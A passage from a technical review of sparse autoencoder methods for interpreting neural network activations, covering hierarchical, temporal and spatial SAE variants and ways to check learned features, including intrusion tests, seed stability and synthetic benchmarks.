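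Latents that share a parent tend to fire together, so KronSAE favours correlated latents within a head. To test whether this helps recover correlations, Kurochkin and colleagues generated 256 features whose correlations formed blocks, compressed them into 64 dimensions with a small autoencoder, and trained SAEs on the result. They compared the true correlation pattern with the dot products between decoder directions, using a coefficient that equals 1 when two matrices are proportional. Across eight patterns, an ordinary TopK SAE averaged 0.12 and KronSAE averaged between 0.17 and 0.30, depending on its settings. The autoencoder that produced the data scored 0.59, so KronSAE recovered only part of the available structure.

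Kurochkin and colleagues describe this as a sanity check, because the blocks suit KronSAE's design. The measure also favours KronSAE because of how its decoder is initialised. Each decoder direction starts as the sum of its two parents' encoder directions, so two latents with a common parent begin with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. KronSAE therefore has blocks of overlapping directions before training. The test measures overlap between directions, which need not match how often latents fire together.

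On Gemma-2-2B, KronSAE had less absorption than a TopK SAE and split features about as often. It does learn different directions, but the reason for the lower absorption is unclear because KronSAE differs from an ordinary SAE in both its firing rule and its number of parameters. With 16,384 latents and heads of this size, its encoder computes 8,192 values instead of 16,384.

### Features with several parents

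Tree SAE and HSAE, two designs that learn a hierarchy of latents, allow each latent only one parent. A latent for gene therapy could then belong under genetics or medical treatment, but not both. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes the adaptive graph SAE (AG-SAE), which lets a latent have any number of parents, including none.

AG-SAE starts from a trained dictionary and searches for the best complete set of parents for each latent. All the parents must usually be active when the child latent is, and their combined contribution to the reconstruction must resemble the child's. The child must also reduce the reconstruction error beyond what its parents achieve. A set must outperform its subsets and other candidate sets by a margin, which excludes parents that add nothing.

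The graph then changes the dictionary. AG-SAE writes each child's direction as

d_c = Σ_p δ_p d_p + r_c

where the sum runs over the parents and r_c is specific to the child. It moves the parents' shares back to the parents' latents, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If a gene therapy latent has absorbed part of the genetics direction, this step returns it. AG-SAE also adds latents where errors persist, then recomputes the whole graph and repeats the cycle.

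The repair requires a parent latent to be active with its child, but when absorption is complete, the genetics latent never fires on gene therapy articles and so fails this requirement. That may be one reason a single round of the repair reduced absorption in a trained SAE only from 42% to 28%.

Shen and colleagues tested the graph on 24 synthetic features, eight with no parent, eight with one and eight with two. A child could fire only when all its parents did. AG-SAE identified every parent set correctly. Tree SAE and HSAE each found two of the eight single parents and none of the pairs, because they cannot represent a feature with two parents. But an ordinary SAE also recovered all 24 features and reconstructed the data almost perfectly, so in this test the graph described features that ordinary training could already find. A Matryoshka SAE recovered only 19 features and Tree SAE only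 ten, so unsuitable structure can make a dictionary worse.

The next table shows results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. All the methods explained between 66% and 68% of the variance. They had about 50 active latents per token, except Tree SAE, which had 41.

| | Absorption | Accuracy of automatic explanations | Relations that passed all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, graph added afterwards | 51.4% | 80.0% | 40.6% |
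| Matryoshka SAE, graph added afterwards | 12.7% | 81.0% | 25.4% |
| Tree SAE | 5.1% | 75.1% | 18.8% |
| HSAE | 10.2% | 79.9% | 51.1% |
| AG-SAE | 9.2% | 86.4% | 69.6% |

The Matryoshka SAE achieved most of the drop in absorption without learning a graph. AG-SAE also uses a dictionary with several levels, so its advantage over the ordinary SAE can't all be due to the graph. Repairing a fixed SAE gives clearer evidence that the graph itself helps.

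The last column favours AG-SAE because two of the three checks resemble the rules used to build its graph. The third check is more convincing, though it shows a smaller advantage. A language model judged from the latents' labels whether each relation made sense. For latents with several parents, 75% of AG-SAE's relations passed, compared with 58% for the graph added to an ordinary SAE.

### Parents, super-topics and covariances

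About 23% of AG-SAE's active latents had parents, and about a quarter of those had more than one. One latent, for references to appellants in court cases, had three: appellate expressions, forms of the word "appeal", and parties to litigation. It fired in 442 of the 448 places where all three parents were active, but in at most 38% of the places where any one of them was. The older models of dependence cannot express this rule exactly:

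| | What links features? | When can a linked feature occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated topic model | A covariance for each pair of topics | Always, but it is more likely when a positively correlated topic is present |
| Pachinko allocation | Shared super-topics | When at least one of its super-topics is present |
| KronSAE | Shared base or extension values | When both parents are positive |
| AG-SAE | Any number of parent latents | Usually when all its parents are active |

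KronSAE's parents have no decoder direction of their own, just as a super-topic has no words. AG-SAE's parents are ordinary latents, so a person can inspect them and use them separately.

Covariance is symmetric, so it also can't distinguish a strict hierarchy from a loose association. For example, gene therapy never occurs without genetics, yet genetics is more strongly correlated with disease, which often occurs without it.

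A covariance prior would still have one advantage over Matryoshka SAEs and AG-SAE, which use their structure only during training. As in the correlated topic model, it would also help to infer which features are present in a new input. Suppose an activation fits "genetics and disease" and "genetics and astronomy" equally well because the directions overlap. An L1 penalty can't choose between the two codes if their latents have the same total size, but a prior that includes the correlations could.

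Matryoshka SAEs, KronSAE and AG-SAE all do without a learned logistic-normal prior or a full covariance matrix. Such a prior would be hard to train for several reasons:

- **Size.** With 16,384 latents, a covariance matrix has 134 million distinct entries. The dictionary itself has only 38 million numbers for Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions.
- **Rare pairs.** Two independent latents that each fire on 0.01% of tokens fire together about 2.5 times in 250 million tokens, far too rarely to estimate their covariance well.
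- **Exact zeros.** A logistic-normal prior rules these out, so the SAE would also need a model of which latents are active. Even a model with only pairwise links would generally have to sum over 2^16,384 possible sets to compute exact probabilities.
- **Inference.** The prior would link latents even where their directions don't overlap, which would make a single pass through a simple encoder less accurate still.

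A matrix of low rank or with few nonzero entries would have far fewer parameters. But the SAE would have to estimate them from its own latents, which may already be wrong. After complete absorption, the genetics and gene therapy latents never fire together, so their correlation is −0.22 instead of 0.41. A prior learned from these latents would reinforce the absorption.

### SAE losses ignore the order of tokens

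Features also depend on their own values at other positions. An article about genetics usually stays on the subject for many tokens. Yet the usual SAE loss is a sum over tokens, so shuffling the tokens together with their codes leaves it unchanged.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, prove what this means when we interpret the loss as a search for the most probable code. If R is the sparsity penalty on one token's code, the matching prior over T tokens is

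p(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ Σₜ R(zₜ)) = Πₜ exp(−λR(zₜ))

The prior is a product of factors with the same form, one per token, so it treats the tokens' codes as independent and assumes that every token has the same distribution of active latents.

Activations don't fit this description. Lubana and colleagues found that the previous 500 tokens explain up to 80% of an activation's variance, although 500 directions would explain a fair amount by chance in a space of a few thousand dimensions. Activations also vary in more dimensions later in a text, which suggests they contain more features, but a TopK SAE uses the same number of latents for every token. If that number is too small for the local dimension of the data, the SAE can keep its error low only by using different sets of latents for nearby activations, which splits features.

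The proof shows that the loss does not reward consistency between tokens, but not that the loss prevents it. An SAE can recover correlated features even though its prior is factorised, and for the same reason a genetics latent can fire throughout an article. Each activation also contains information about earlier tokens, so the encoder doesn't need those tokens as separate inputs to detect the article's subject.

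### Splitting activations into predictable and novel parts

Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which divides the code for each activation into a predictable part pₜ and a novel part nₜ:

xₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ)

Both parts use the same dictionary D. An attention layer computes pₜ as a weighted combination of codes from earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the current activation. An ordinary SAE encoder then computes nₜ from the remainder, xₜ − Dpₜ. The sparsity requirement and the prior that treats tokens as independent apply only to nₜ.

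On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations on web text as well as the best ordinary SAE. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's size but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, compared with 66% for the novel part. So the novel part, which works like an ordinary SAE, still accounts for most of the differences between activations.

The predictable codes reflected the structure of longer passages. In 50 synthetic stories, tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than tokens from different events, while ordinary SAE codes had low similarity in both cases. The predictable codes also matched the correct reading of sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. Ordinary SAE codes matched the misleading reading, where "man" is a noun.

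Some of this smoothness is built in, because a weighted average over earlier tokens tends to change slowly. A moving average of ordinary SAE latents would probably also look smoother than the latents themselves. Lubana and colleagues got stronger evidence from an intervention. They gave the model sequences of words generated by a random walk on a graph, then replaced the last token's code with that of another word. With predictable codes, the model's next-word predictions changed as the graph implied for four of the nine words. None of the other codes allowed this kind of edit.

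Temporal Feature Analysis trains a different dictionary, but its individual latents aren't easier to use in every respect. The predictable code is dense, so people would mostly inspect the novel latents. If context fully predicts the subject of an article, a genetics latent in the novel part needs to fire only when the subject first appears. Someone who used it to find genetics tokens would miss most of them, much as with absorption. The split also depends on the layer, and in a deeper layer of Llama the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction.

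Like Temporal Feature Analysis, second-order blind identification uses differences in how quickly signals change, but it separates individual sources. Temporal Feature Analysis guarantees at most a separation into two parts, each of which may contain many features.

### Rewarding consistency between neighbouring tokens

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep all the latents sparse and change only the training loss. They start from a Matryoshka SAE with two levels and reserve the first 20% of latents for high-level features. For these latents, they add a contrastive loss, whose main term for a token from text i is

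−log [ exp s(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, zₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾) ]

Here s is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over all the texts in the batch. The loss is low when a token's code resembles the preceding token's code more than it resembles codes from other texts. In a batch of two texts, if a token's code has a similarity of 0.9 to the preceding token's code and 0.1 to the code from the other text, the fraction is 0.69. If all codes were identical, the fraction would be 0.5, so making every latent constant would give a higher loss.

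On Gemma-2-2B, Temporal SAEs explained 75% of the variance and had the same explanation scores as Matryoshka SAEs. Their high-level latents changed less between neighbouring tokens. In tests on exam questions, small sets of latents were better for identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and about as good for identifying parts of speech. Steering with the high-level latents produced more coherent text than steering with other SAEs.

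Smoothing alone doesn't explain these gains. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on differences between neighbouring codes in a smaller model, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for identifying the subject and 10 for identifying the question. The contrastive loss rewards latents for carrying information that distinguishes one text from another, which is close to what the question test measures. It doesn't model dependence between features, because it doesn't estimate how long each feature lasts or which features occur together.

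Which tokens are paired also has a large effect. Comparing each token with a random earlier one, instead of the one just before it, raised accuracy at identifying the question by 11 points and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 10. The latents therefore depend on which similarities the researcher chooses to reward.

### Neighbouring patches in images

Vision models divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each. An ordinary SAE may use different latents for neighbouring patches of the same lawn. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a Markov random field, a prior that directly links each patch's code only to those of nearby patches.

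Their Spatial-SAE writes the code for patch i as zᵢ = sᵢ + rᵢ. The smooth part sᵢ is for content that patches share, such as grass, and the innovation part rᵢ is for local details, such as a thin pole. Besides the reconstruction error and L1 penalties, the loss contains

(μ/2) [ Σ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ Σ ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² ]

The first and last sums run over pairs of neighbouring patches, μ sets the strength of the prior, and κ is just large enough to keep the terms for r from summing to a negative number. The prior favours smooth codes that agree between neighbours and innovation codes that differ.

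For example, suppose a row of six patches has grass in the middle four. A single grass latent with a value of 1 on those patches changes twice along the row, so its differences add up to 2. If two latents alternate across the grass patches, each changes four times and the total is 8. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases, so only the new term favours the single latent.

The encoder estimates the smooth part of a patch from its neighbours alone, and the innovation part from the remainder. This resembles Temporal Feature Analysis, except that both parts are sparse. The prior links each latent only to itself in other patches, so it does not model whether different features, such as grass and trees, occur together.

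Mencattini and colleagues report that Spatial-SAE recovered synthetic features better than an ordinary SAE in an average of 288 of 300 settings across four types of SAE. It did better in all 300 settings with TopK and BatchTopK, but in about 257 with ReLU. Spatial-SAE had an advantage that would not exist on real data, because it received the true smooth and innovation parts separately, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum.

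In a second set of tests, the model with the two parts but no spatial penalty already beat the ordinary SAE in 98% to 99% of 159 settings. Adding a weak penalty improved recovery further in at least 91% of them. A strong penalty helped less often and made many results worse when the number of latents or dimensions varied. The 288 wins are therefore mostly evidence that knowing the two parts helps, though a well-tuned penalty also improved recovery.

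The tests on DINOv2, a vision model, are more informative because Spatial-SAE had to estimate both parts from the activations. For each labelled category, such as grass or ceiling, Mencattini and colleagues found the latent that best matched the labelled patches and divided its score by that of a supervised classifier. The table gives the averages for TopK SAEs.

| | Active latents per patch | Variance explained | Match with labels |
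|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary SAE | 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% |
| Spatial-SAE | 16 | 52.4% | 65.4% |
| Spatial-SAE | 64 | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Spatial-SAE | 256 | 69.1% | 57.3% |

With 16 active latents, Spatial-SAE matched the labels clearly better than the ordinary SAE but explained 18 percentage points less of the variance. Reducing the ordinary SAE to eight active latents barely improved its match, so worse reconstruction alone does not explain the gain. But Spatial-SAE needed 256 active latents to reconstruct almost as well as the ordinary SAE did with 16, and with that many it no longer matched the labels better.

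In separate tests with a simpler encoder, adding the spatial penalty to a two-part model raised the match by about 6.5 points. Smoothing the entire code equally strongly, without an innovation part, gave a match about 6 points lower than the two-part model. With a stronger penalty, plain smoothing reached a 66% match but explained only 42% of the variance. So smoothing can produce much of the improvement, and the innovation part mainly reduces the loss of explained variance. Training on images with shuffled patches would test more directly whether the gain depends on real spatial structure, because it removes that structure but keeps the penalty.

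The loss in reconstruction was largest for fine detail, with a gap in explained variance of 11 points for the slowest changes across an image and 37 points for the fastest. Mencattini and colleagues consider this acceptable because the labelled regions mostly vary slowly. But the labels cover objects and surfaces, not edges or fine textures, and the network may well use those too.

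## How can one tell a real feature from an artefact of the method?

Labels can show whether latents match known categories, such as grass or ceilings, but nobody has a complete list of a network's features. Topic-model and ICA researchers had the same problem with topics and components. They asked people whether topics made sense, repeated analyses to see which components reappeared, and tested their methods on artificial data with known sources. SAE researchers now use versions of all three checks, but each misses some kinds of merging or splitting.

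### Can people spot the intruder?

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether topic models that predict words better also have topics that make more sense to people. They fitted LDA, the correlated topic model and pLSI (an older model with no prior on the topic shares) to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Each model had 50, 100 or 150 topics. They held out a fifth of the documents to measure prediction and paid online workers to do two tasks.

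In word intrusion, a person sees a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, and has to find the intruder. "Apple" is easy to find among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". The intruder is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so people can't identify it just because it is rare. One LDA topic had the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words.

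In topic intrusion, a person sees the title and first sentences of a document with four topics, each shown by its eight top words. Three are the document's largest topics, and the fourth is an intruder with a small share, which the person tries to pick out. The score is the average of log(θ_true/θ_chosen), where θ_true is the intruder's share of the document and θ_chosen is the share of the topic the person picked. A correct answer scores 0. If the intruder has a share of 0.001 and the person picks a topic with a share of 0.05, the score is −3.9. An article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well, while the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce, scored badly.

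The correlated topic model predicted held-out words best in most settings. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave a typical word about 4% more probability than LDA did. But it scored worst on both tasks that used human judges, while LDA scored best on word intrusion in most settings. Models that predicted better tended to have less coherent topics.

Chang and colleagues suggest that correlated topics may have confused people, since an intruder could come from a closely related topic, such as "bacteria" among genetics words. Such confusion probably explains little of the difference, because they picked intruders at random. If a topic has five close relatives among 149 others, the intruder comes from one of them about 3% of the time. Each model also had its own fitting algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show that modelling correlation makes topics worse. Li and McCallum's judges preferred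 topics from pachinko allocation, which also represents correlations.

Word intrusion can detect a topic that merges unrelated subjects, such as genetics and football, but correlation mostly merges related ones. If a topic's top words were "genome", "dna", "genetic", "disease" and "bacteria", almost anyone would spot "telescope" as the intruder, so the merger would go unnoticed. Word intrusion can't detect splitting either, because people judge one topic at a time and two near-copies would both look fine. Topic intrusion would expose the copies only if one happened to be the intruder for an article that uses the other, which would be rare with 150 topics.

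### Intruders among text fragments

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted word intrusion to SAEs. The evaluator sees five text fragments, four that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and tries to pick out the intruder. They tried this themselves on 56 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the latents scored above 80%. Scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so a model can probably do most of the judging.

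The four activating fragments always come from the same tenth of the latent's range of activations, which can hide a merger of two features. Suppose a latent fires strongly on genetics and weakly on disease. The strongest fragments would all be about genetics and the weakest all about disease, so each set would look coherent. Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five fragments activate the latent but one comes from a different tenth. When four came from the top tenth and one from the bottom, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. Many latents therefore seem to respond to different things at different strengths. Such a latent could be two merged features or one feature that varies by degree.

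Most studies score written explanations of latents, as Cunningham and colleagues did. In the version from *SAEBench* (2025), a language model uses the explanation to predict which of 14 text sequences activate the latent. Ten of the sequences are random. If the latent is too rare to fire on any of those ten, always answering "inactive" is right 71% of the time, so an accuracy of 80% is only about nine percentage points better than ignoring the explanation.

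Averages over latents can also mislead. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents with the largest share of the total activation were harder to interpret than the rest. They were also more often redundant, meaning another latent had nearly the same decoder direction. Zhang and Wang therefore give these latents more weight and score redundancy separately from interpretability. Redundancy scores can expose duplicates that no test of individual latents would find, but they would miss a feature split among latents with perpendicular directions.

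### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

SAE researchers often rely on reconstruction error, as topic-model researchers relied on held-out probability. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) tested this measure on 3,200 independent features with random directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at once, and the SAEs had the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number on each input, explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three features.

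When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, each of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Correlation between features can't have caused these errors, because the features were independent.

They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them:

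| | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This seems right, but the partly random SAEs they tested still learned a lot. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This still allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting point, and the encoder could learn when each latent should fire. Explanation scores depend only on when a latent fires, so they can be high even if its decoder direction is wrong.

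### Which components come back?

ICA algorithms usually start from random directions, and different starts can give different components. Himberg and Hyvärinen, in *ICASSO*, introduced a tool in 2003 that shows which components are reliable, and a journal version with Esposito followed in 2004. Icasso works as follows:

1. Run FastICA many times, with a new random start, a resampled data set, or both. Each resampled set has the original size, but its samples are drawn with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
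2. Pool the components from all runs and compute the absolute correlation between every pair.
3. Cluster the components by these correlations.
4. Score each cluster by the average correlation among its members minus their average correlation with components outside it.

One way to check whether a component is real is to run ICA many times, from new starting points or on resampled data, and cluster the resulting components by similarity. Each cluster's score is the average similarity between its members minus their average similarity to components outside it. If these averages are 0.95 and 0.10, the score is 0.85; a perfect cluster scores 1. New starting points show whether the algorithm stops at different local optima, and resampling shows whether there are enough data. If two sources have a circular joint distribution, the runs return different axes in the same plane, and the clusters are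 loose.

Himberg and Hyvärinen demonstrated Icasso on a two-minute recording of the magnetic field around a person's head. They reduced 122 sensors to 20 dimensions and ran FastICA 15 times, which gave 300 components in 20 clusters. The tightest clusters included signals from eye movements, the heartbeat, biting and a digital watch. The cluster ranked fourth was just as reproducible, but nobody knew what caused it. Ranking by stability thus picked out a component that a test based on human judgement might have rejected.

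### SAEs trained from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did a similar test on SAEs. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds for the initial weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

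Only 42% of the latents were shared between seeds. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They pair up the columns aᵢ and bⱼ of two dictionaries and compute the mean correlation coefficient, a measure from the ICA literature:

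MCC = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ·bⱼ| / (‖aᵢ‖‖bⱼ‖)

The sum runs over the n pairs of the best one-to-one matching. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an average cosine of about 0.80. Averaging cosines instead of counting those above a threshold doesn't fully explain the better result, since 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58. The SAEs were also half as wide and used activations from a different part of the network, and the researchers chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. Common latents agreed much better than rare ones, with average cosines of 0.96 for the most frequent group and 0.51 for the rarest.

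SAEs trained from different seeds can differ even when both have learned the true features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 features. The MCC was 0.95 between an SAE and the true features, but only 0.77 between two SAEs. The first comparison uses only the 80 latents that best match the features, while the second also includes the 80 spare latents, which had no unique feature to learn. When 80 latents had to represent 800 features, the two scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

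In a larger study, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents had little effect on reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, but together they spanned similar subspaces in every run.

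In a synthetic test with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 features had their own directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each run divided the plane differently. The same ambiguity arises in independent subspace analysis, where the data determine a plane but not its axes. Comparing subspaces across seeds could therefore reveal a multidimensional feature that an SAE has split.

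Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatic explanations of the latents still scored well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply, so the failure was visible in stability but not in the explanation scores.

Studies disagree about which SAEs are the most stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents were stable with an L1 penalty, compared with 52% for TopK at a similar L0, though the L1 SAE explained less of the variance. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more stable, but Song and colleagues got the most agreement from TopK and BatchTopK.

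### A stable component can be a stable mixture

Repeating an analysis exposes errors that vary from run to run, but not errors caused by the objective, which recur every time. When two sources have a correlation of 0.5, at least one of the two ICA outputs has a correlation of 0.259 or more with the wrong source. New starting points and resampling don't change this, so Icasso would still report a tight cluster. Similarly, "genetics plus disease" would come back in every run on the 100 articles.

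Different seeds should also reproduce hedging. With one latent for genetics and gene therapy, the reconstruction loss has a single best direction, which contains 0.30 of gene therapy per unit of genetics. Absorption can be just as reproducible because it lowers the loss. Agreement between seeds therefore does not rule out merging, and comparing seeds detects splitting only when the split is arbitrary, as with latents that divide a circle.

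The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 makes this worse. The hedged latent has a cosine of 0.96 with the pure genetics direction, so it would count as the same latent. Even a direction halfway between two perpendicular features would pass, because its cosine with each is 0.71.

A better test for mixing is to change how often the features occur together. Raising the number of genetics articles that cover gene therapy from 10 to 30 would turn the hedged latent's direction by 24°, but would not move a latent that represents genetics alone. The cosine between the two hedged directions is still 0.92, so researchers would have to measure the change in angle and not just count matching latents. Chanin and colleagues' hedging degree is based on a similar idea, but changes the width of the SAE instead of the data.

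### Data with known features

Synthetic data allow a direct check for mixing because the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 features with nearly random directions. The generator builds each sample in four steps:

1. Draw one number per feature from a Gaussian distribution with correlation matrix Σ.
2. Turn on each feature whose number exceeds its threshold. A feature that should be on 1% of the time has a threshold of 2.33.
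3. Turn off any feature whose parent is off, and keep at most one child of each parent.
4. Give each remaining feature a strength, multiply its direction by that strength, and add up the results.

The first two steps form a Gaussian copula, which lets researchers set the correlations separately from how often each feature fires. The hierarchy covers 10,880 features in 128 trees, and an average of 34 features are active per sample. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

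The main scores are explained variance, the MCC with the true directions, and F1. For F1, each latent is a detector for the feature whose direction it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's activations where the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

| | Variance explained | Match with true features |
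|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Poor | Best, with F1 up to about 0.88 |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs | Intermediate | Intermediate, and nearly equal to each other |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | Best | Poor |

Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these features much better than any of the SAEs did. The SAE scores varied very little across five seeds, so unlucky training runs do not explain the shortfall.

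F1 alone can't distinguish merging from absorption. Suppose a latent merges genetics and disease, so it fires on every article about either subject. In a collection of 100 articles, it fires on 40, of which 30 are about genetics. As a genetics detector, it has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86. In another collection, 40 articles are about genetics, and ten of those are on gene therapy. A genetics latent that has lost the gene therapy articles to absorption has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, so its F1 is also 0.86. Precision and recall therefore have to be examined separately. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

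F1 also doesn't penalise two latents for matching the same feature. The benchmark measures this separately by dividing the number of distinct features matched by the number of latents.

### How strong are the correlations?

The benchmark's ordinary correlations are weak. Each off-diagonal entry of Σ is a sum of 25 products of random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its typical size is √25 × 0.1² = 0.05. For two features that are each on 1% of the time, a positive entry of this size makes them fire together about 1.4 times as often as they would by chance. Their on/off correlation is about 0.004, compared with 0.52 for genetics and disease.

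Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the scale of the random numbers from 0 to 0.25. Stronger correlation slightly lowered F1 and raised the explained variance of every SAE except Matryoshka. Hedging would produce both changes. They attribute the Matryoshka exception to latents that rarely fire. The effect on the MCC was mixed.

The generator shrinks the random numbers whenever they would make Σ invalid, which limits the typical entry to about 0.08 however large the scale. The experiment therefore shows that SAEs tolerate weak correlation, but it doesn't test a correlation of 0.5. The hierarchy is a much stronger form of dependence.

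### Why Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct so well

A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. Each choice therefore takes account of the earlier ones, which an ordinary encoder can't do.

*SynthSAEBench* varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more, and every SAE except the Matching Pursuit SAE explained less of the variance. The Matching Pursuit SAE explained more, but its F1 and MCC fell, probably because overlapping directions offer more ways to reproduce an activation with the wrong latents. For example, if features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) are active with values 0.6 and 0.8, a single latent along (0.6, 0.8) reproduces the activation perfectly, so matching pursuit picks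 it, as L1 minimisation did.

Klindt and colleagues reported that more expressive encoders recover sparse codes better. The benchmark suggests this advantage can disappear when the SAE also has to learn the dictionary. Only a test with known features could have shown this, because on a real network the Matching Pursuit SAE would have looked the most accurate.

The value of a synthetic test depends on how closely its data resemble a real network's activations. In the benchmark, features that often occur together don't have more similar directions than other features, but Prieto and colleagues found that they do in small trained networks. An SAE that separates correlated features on the benchmark could therefore still merge them in a language model.
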